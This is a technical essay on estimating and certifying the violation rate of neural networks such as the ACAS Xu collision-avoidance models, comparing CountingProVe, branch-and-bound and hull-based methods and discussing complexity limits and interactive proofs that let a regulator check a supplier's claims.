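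Marzari and colleagues state that φ₃ holds for all 45 networks. The 2024 competition results cast doubt on this because they list violations for instances 96 to 98. If the benchmark numbers its instances from 0 and covers all 45 networks for one property before starting the next, these are φ₃ on networks 1_7, 1_8 and 1_9. This doesn't affect Marzari and colleagues' φ₃ measurements below, which come from networks 1_1 to 1_5.

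### Counting by cutting boxes in half

The exact counter of Marzari and colleagues uses a verifier to check whether a box of inputs contains a violation and whether it contains a safe input. If the box contains both, the counter cuts it in half and repeats the checks on each half. Otherwise, the whole box is either safe or in violation. At the end, the counter adds up the sizes of the boxes in violation.

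On small random networks with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, the counter took between 3.3 and 3.9 hours when the networks had two inputs. With five inputs, it had not finished after 24 hours. It also timed out on the ACAS Xu networks.

The boundary between safe and unsafe inputs explains the jump. Boxes far from the boundary are settled quickly, but boxes that straddle it must be split down to the grid spacing. With a spacing of 0.001, a boundary line through a unit square crosses roughly 1,000 grid cells, while a boundary surface in five dimensions crosses roughly 1,000⁴, or 10¹².

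The running times for the two-input networks depend more on this method than on the difficulty of the networks. A network of that shape has at most 279,841 linear pieces, so a program could list them and compute the exact violating area without a grid.

### A random path to a small box

CountingProVe, the approximate method in the same paper, examines only one small box per run:

1. Draw random inputs from the current box and keep those that are violations.
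2. Cut the box along one input at the median of these violations, so that about half of them lie on each side.
3. Toss a coin to choose a side, and discard the other.
4. After s cuts, count the violations in the remaining box exactly.
5. Multiply this count by 2ˢ, and then by 2^(−β) as a safety margin.

The program does this t times, divides the smallest result by the size of the domain, and reports that as a lower bound on the violation rate. To get an upper bound, it applies the same procedure to the safe inputs and subtracts the resulting bound from 100%.

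The proof that the lower bound is valid does not depend on where the cuts fall. Each coin toss keeps any particular violation with probability ½, so a violation survives s cuts with probability 1/2ˢ. On average, the remaining box therefore contains V/2ˢ of the V violations, and a run returns 2^(−β) × V.

By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity exceeds k times its average with probability at most 1/k. A run therefore returns more than V with probability at most 2^(−β). The reported minimum exceeds V only if all t runs do, which has probability at most 2^(−βt).

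Marzari and colleagues set β = 0.02 and t = 350. A single run guarantees almost nothing, since its failure probability is bounded only by 2^(−0.02), or 98.6%. Taking the minimum of 350 runs lowers that bound to 2^(−βt) = 2^(−7) = 1/128, or 0.8%. Both ends of the interval can fail, so the guarantee for the whole interval is 98.4%, slightly below the 99% that the paper states.

The proof also assumes an exact count in the last box. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) says that ProVe, the tool that does this counting, overestimates the unsafe region down to a chosen precision. An overestimate could push the lower bound above the true rate. The effect seems small in practice, because Marzari and colleagues got identical intervals when they replaced ProVe with other counters.

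### A valid bound can be a loose one

The proof does not rule out a lower bound that is far too low. Even a program that always reports 0% would satisfy the theorem. Taking the minimum of the 350 runs increases this risk, because the bound is 0% if even one run ends in a box without violations.

The safety margin also limits how narrow the interval can be. With perfectly balanced cuts, each run would return exactly 2^(−β) times the true value, so we can predict the interval. For one of the two-input networks, whose exact violation rate is 55.22%, the predictions are close to what Marzari and colleagues measured:

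| β | Runs | Prediction for perfect cuts | Measured interval | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5 | 19.5% to 84.2% | 19.39% to 84.35% | 32 seconds |
| 0.1 | 70 | 51.5% to 58.2% | 51.36% to 59.17% | 8 minutes |
| 0.02 | 350 | 54.5% to 55.8% | 54.13% to 57.5% | 34 minutes |

When violations are rare, the margin reduces the lower bound by 1.4% of the small violation rate, which hardly matters, but raises the upper bound by 1.4% of the safe rate, which is almost 1.4 percentage points. With β = 0.02, even a network with no violations will almost never have an upper bound below 1.4%.

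For property φ₂ on the ACAS Xu networks, the intervals bounding the violation rate averaged 2.83 percentage points wide and took about four hours each to compute. The interval for network 2_7 was 2.35% to 5.22%. For property φ₃, the upper bounds for five networks without violations ranged from 2.26% to 2.88%.

A yes/no verifier proved in 74 seconds that network 3_3 has no violations of φ₂. CountingProVe took 245 minutes on the same network and property, about 200 times as long, and returned an interval of 0% to 2.54%. For network 4_2, the verifier's proof took 85 seconds. Where a complete proof of safety is possible, it is faster and more informative than this kind of estimate.

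CountingProVe would need a β of about 0.0000014 and nearly five million runs to lower its upper bound for a violation-free network to one in a million. At the measured speed, those runs would take about six years, even with perfect cuts.

Plain sampling is also a strong alternative to CountingProVe, which drew three million samples to place each cut in the ACAS Xu experiments. By Hoeffding's inequality, the samples for the first cut alone would give the violation rate to within 0.1 percentage points at 99% confidence. The four-hour calculation that follows produces a wider interval, and its guarantee is also probabilistic.

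(The paper translates the lower bound for network 2_7 into at least 23,547 violations on a grid with spacing 0.001. That figure fits a grid with two inputs. If all five inputs ranged over 1,001 values, 2.35% would be about 24 trillion.)

### Is CountingProVe a polynomial-time algorithm?

Marzari and colleagues argue that, under certain conditions, repeated cuts can make an instance small enough for even an exponential-time verifier to solve quickly. If each cut reduces an instance of size N by at least a fixed fraction, about log N cuts leave an instance of constant size.

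Whether this works depends on what N measures. Suppose first that N is the length of the problem's description, as usual. For a network with 100 binary inputs and a description of 10,000 bits, the base-2 logarithm of N is about 13, and 13 cuts leave 87 inputs free and all the neurons in place. Counting the violations in the last box is then nearly as hard as counting them in the original domain.

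The experiments use the number of grid points as N when setting the number of cuts. In this example N is 2¹⁰⁰, so about 100 cuts leave a handful of points, and running the network on each of them gives the exact number of violations among them. This version does take polynomial time if every cut removes a fixed fraction of the points.

A cut at the median of the violations found doesn't guarantee progress. If they all lie close to one edge, the cut leaves a thin slice on one side and almost the whole box on the other. Cutting through the middle of the box would guarantee progress, but could put every violation on the same side. The lower bound would still be valid, but often 0%.

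A polynomial-time algorithm can therefore guarantee a valid bound, but not one within a fixed factor of the true count, unless NP = RP.

### Bounds that are certain

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) uses a systematic search instead of randomness. Its algorithm keeps a list of boxes that together cover the domain. For each box, it quickly computes a range that must contain the network's outputs. If the whole range is safe or in violation, the algorithm is done with that box. Otherwise, the box has to be split in two. The algorithm splits the boxes with the highest probability first.

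At any point in the search, the total probability of the boxes proven to violate the property is a lower bound on the violation rate. Adding the probability of the undecided boxes gives an upper bound. Both bounds are certain if rounding errors are ignored, as they are in the paper. A user can stop the search whenever the interval is narrow enough.

Two of the networks they tested on φ₂ also appear in the results of Marzari and colleagues:

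| Method | Time | Network 4_3 | Network 4_9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CountingProVe | about 4 hours | 1.3% to 3.61% | 0.10% to 2.61% |
| Branch and bound | 10 seconds | 0.17% to 2.92% | 0.00% to 3.31% |
| Branch and bound | 1 minute | 0.61% to 2.26% | 0.00% to 1.55% |
| Branch and bound | 1 hour | 1.12% to 1.75% | 0.08% to 0.29% |
| ProVe_SLR, an exact counter | 8 h 46 min; 12 h 21 min | 1.43% | 0.15% |

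After one minute, branch and bound had narrower intervals than CountingProVe had after four hours. It also ran on an older desktop without a graphics processor. The exact rates come from earlier work by Marzari and others on faster hardware. (A method that only cuts boxes can be exact only up to some finest resolution, because a slanted boundary never follows the edges of the boxes.)

Boetius and colleagues also compared their branch-and-bound algorithm, whose bounds are certain, with ε-ProVe, a sampling-based tool whose upper bounds hold with 99.9% confidence. In 13 of 36 cases, branch and bound found a tighter bound in less time. In the other cases, a user has to decide whether certainty is worth the extra time or the looser bound.

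The interval narrows more slowly as the boxes shrink. In five dimensions, halving the side of the boxes along the boundary halves the undecided volume but produces 16 times as many boxes. Sixty times as much work should therefore narrow the interval by a factor of about 60^(1/4), or 2.8. Between one minute and one hour, the interval narrowed by a factor of 2.6 for network 4_3. For the other two networks tested, 5_8 and 4_9, the factors were 2.6 and 7.4. At the predicted rate, an interval ten times narrower would take 10,000 times as long.

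The method is much faster when fewer inputs vary. Boetius and colleagues also varied only two of the five inputs around 25 reference points and bounded the probability of each of the five outputs. These 125 problems took 21 seconds each on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier tool on better hardware.

On census data with discrete inputs, the number of input variables again affected running time more than the size of the network did. With four variables, running time hardly changed as networks grew to 10,000 neurons. With ten neurons, the algorithm handled seven variables in under 30 minutes but exceeded the one-hour limit with eight. According to the paper, the larger networks in this test may not have had more complicated boundaries.

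### Inputs that are not equally likely

In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) use normally distributed inputs instead of uniform ones. Their method samples points near the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs and fits a regression tree to them, which divides the input space into boxes through a series of yes/no cuts. The cuts tend to follow the boundary, so fewer boxes straddle it. A verifier then checks each box, so the sampling affects the method's speed but not the validity of its result.

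On nine ACAS Xu networks, this method gave guaranteed intervals 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points wide in 47 to 386 seconds. ProbStar, which follows the network's linear pieces, gave wider intervals on all nine and took 145 to 747 seconds. A basic version of branch and bound reached the two-hour limit every time.

That last comparison makes branch and bound look worse than it is. Branch and bound gives valid bounds whenever it stops, but Li and colleagues list none for the runs that timed out. They did report its bounds after at most 30 minutes in a second experiment, which used imitations of the same networks with a different activation function. Those intervals were between 1.6 and 23 points wide, compared with 1.4 to 7.8 points for their own method. They also chose their settings by trying 250 combinations on network 1_6, one of the nine test networks and the one with the narrowest interval.

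The rates are not comparable with those of Boetius and colleagues, because Li and colleagues use a different distribution and count an output as a violation of φ₂ if "clear of conflict" has the *lowest* score.

Computing bounds that hold with certainty is therefore practical for five inputs if an uncertainty of about one percentage point is acceptable. None of these experiments produced such an upper bound near one in a million for a network that has violations.

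### The price of "below θ"

Suppose a supplier promises that a network's violation rate is below some threshold θ. The cost of checking this depends mainly on the *margin*, the range just above θ in which either answer is acceptable. The following table assumes binary inputs and a general ReLU network:

| Rates to tell apart | Randomness | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| at most θ, or at least θ + η | yes | sampling, in time polynomial in 1/η |
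| at most θ, or at least 2θ, for tiny θ | yes | NP-hard; polynomial time with an NP oracle |
| below θ, or not | no help known | PP-complete for fixed θ between 0 and 1 |
| at most θ, or at least θ + 0.1 | no | no polynomial-time method known |

Random sampling is enough when the guarantee allows an absolute margin of error. For example, checking whether the violation rate is below 1%, with either answer acceptable if the rate is between 1% and 2%, takes thousands of random runs.

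With a relative margin, distinguishing a violation rate of at most θ from one of at least 2θ becomes computationally demanding once θ is too small for sampling. For a network with 100 binary inputs and θ = 2⁻¹⁰¹, a rate of at most θ means no violations and a rate of at least 2θ means one or more, so distinguishing them is the ordinary verification question. With a solver for such questions, counters based on random parity constraints can handle any θ.

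Without a margin, one input can decide the answer. If θ is one half and there are 2¹⁰⁰ inputs, adding or removing one violation changes the rate by about 10⁻³⁰. Sampling would need about 10⁶⁰ runs to detect that difference. Boetius and colleagues prove that branch and bound eventually reaches a decision under mild conditions, one of which is that the true rate does not equal θ. If the two are equal, the interval may keep shrinking around θ forever without settling the answer.

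### Why nobody knows how to do without coin tosses

It seems we could replace random inputs with a fixed list of well-spread test inputs, since a good list exists. If we draw s random inputs, the chance that they misjudge a particular network's violation rate by 0.1 or more is at most 2 × e^(−0.02s). At most 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ networks can be described in 100,000 bits. With 3.5 million inputs, the chances of misjudging each of these networks add up to less than 1, so at least one list of 3.5 million inputs estimates all their violation rates to within 0.1.

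However, the argument does not produce the list, and checking a candidate list against all 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ networks is impossible. An obvious choice such as a regular grid fails, because someone can build a network that behaves well only at those points.

This problem is central to *derandomization*, the study of whether algorithms can do without random numbers. A ReLU network can imitate any logical circuit on binary inputs by computing "and" as max(0, a + b − 1) and "not" as 1 − a. Given any randomised algorithm that is right with probability at least 2/3, we can fix its ordinary input and turn the remaining computation into a network whose inputs are the random bits. If "yes" answers count as violations, the violation rate is either at least 2/3 or at most 1/3, so an estimate within 0.1 is enough to distinguish the two cases.

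A deterministic polynomial-time estimator would thus make randomness unnecessary for every problem in BPP, so P would equal BPP. Most theorists expect that the two are equal. Russell Impagliazzo and Avi Wigderson showed in 1997 that they are if some problem solvable in exponential time requires circuits of exponential size. Their construction would then also supply the missing test inputs.

But proving that such an estimator exists is probably very difficult. Impagliazzo, Valentine Kabanets and Wigderson showed in 2002 that a proof would imply that some problems in nondeterministic exponential time have no polynomial-size circuits, which would settle a long-standing question. This obstacle does not arise for networks with few inputs, such as the ACAS Xu networks, because a deterministic search through boxes is feasible.

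### What a regulator could check

A regulator may not want to trust a supplier's calculation or repeat all of it. A violating input proves that a violation exists, and anyone can check it by running the network once.

Checking a claimed violation is simple, but it still needs rules about rounding. Ladner and colleagues run each claimed violation through one fixed version of the software. The input must meet the property's conditions exactly. If the output misses the violation condition by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool that reported the violation still gets its points, but the result does not count against a tool that reported no violations. Claims of safety get less scrutiny. If tools disagree, the claim of safety is accepted unless the tool that reports a violation can produce it.

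To support an interval found by branch and bound, the supplier can give the regulator the tree of cuts. The regulator then recomputes the output range for each settled box. This takes about half the original work, because the regulator skips the intermediate boxes, and a tree of two-way cuts has almost as many of those as final ones. If an absolute margin is enough, the regulator can sample instead and needs no evidence from the supplier.

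### Proving that there are many violations

When violations are very rare, sampling fails and a complete list may be far too long. In 1986, Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser found a way to avoid both problems using an *interactive proof*, in which a powerful prover answers random challenges from a checker with limited computing time.

Suppose the prover claims that a network with 100 binary inputs has at least 2⁶⁰ violations, a rate of about one in a trillion. The checker picks 61 random parity constraints and asks the prover for a violation that meets all of them. Checking the answer takes one run of the network.

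If the claim is true, such a violation exists with probability at least ½ − ⅛ = 3/8. The ½ is the expected number of such violations among 2⁶⁰, and subtracting ⅛ corrects for cases where there is more than one. If there are at most half as many violations as claimed, the probability is at most ¼.

Over 1,000 rounds, with new constraints in each, an honest prover can answer at least 375 times on average, and a dishonest one at most 250 times. If the checker requires 313 correct answers, the chance of a wrong verdict is below 0.05%, whether or not the prover is honest. The checker runs the network at most 1,000 times, while finding a single violation by sampling would take about three trillion runs. The prover needs only a solver that can find violations under parity constraints.

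The method cannot establish that violations are *rare*, because a prover can always pretend to have found none. Proving that many inputs are safe does not help either, because a relative error of 1% still allows a violation rate of about 1%, much like the upper bounds of CountingProVe. A general proof of this kind for tiny rates, with a fixed number of rounds, could also prove that a network has no violations. Ravi Boppana, Johan Håstad and Stathis Zachos showed in 1987 that the polynomial hierarchy would then collapse.

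### Proving an exact count

With more rounds, a prover can convince a checker of the exact count. Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan introduced the *sum-check protocol* for this in 1990. It first turns a formula into a polynomial. "Not a" becomes 1 − a, "a or b" becomes 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), and "and" becomes multiplication. On binary inputs, the polynomial is 1 for solutions and 0 otherwise, so its sum over all binary inputs is the count.

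Take (x₁ or x₂) and (x₂ or x₃), which has five solutions. Its polynomial is

P = [1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)] × [1 − (1 − x₂)(1 − x₃)].

In the first round, the prover leaves x₁ as an unknown X, adds up P over the four settings of x₂ and x₃, and sends the result, 2 + X. The checker confirms that its values at 0 and 1 add up to 5. The checker then picks a random number, say 4, and both sides fix x₁ at 4. The prover now has to show that the remaining sum is 2 + 4 = 6, and the next round does the same with x₂:

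| Round | Prover sends | Values at 0 and 1 | Random number | Next claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 + X | 2 + 3 = 5 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 + X − 3X² | 4 + 2 = 6 | 2 | −6 |
| 3 | 2X − 4 | −4 − 2 = −6 | 5 | 6 |

After the last round, no sum is left. The checker computes P(4, 2, 5) directly from the formula, gets (−2) × (−3) = 6, and accepts.

A prover who claims six solutions has to send a false polynomial in the first round, such as 2 + 2X. This polynomial agrees with the true one only at X = 0, so almost any random value of X leaves the prover with another false claim. At X = 4, for example, the prover would have to defend a value of 10 when the true value is 6. In general, two different polynomials of degree D agree at no more than D points.

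The real protocol does its arithmetic modulo a large prime, which keeps the numbers short. With 100 variables, 400 clauses and a prime above 2¹⁰⁰, a false count passes every round with probability below 10⁻²⁵.

To use the protocol on a neural network, we write the network's arithmetic as a formula, with extra variables for the intermediate bits. The input determines these bits, so each violation still corresponds to exactly one solution. But an ACAS Xu network performs about 13,000 multiplications, and a circuit that multiplies two 32-bit numbers has at least a thousand gates. The formula would have more than ten million variables, and the protocol would need one round for each.

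The checker's work grows polynomially with the size of the formula, but the prover's grows exponentially with any known method, because each message is a sum over all settings of the remaining variables. Five 32-bit inputs alone have 2¹⁶⁰ settings, or about 10⁴⁸.
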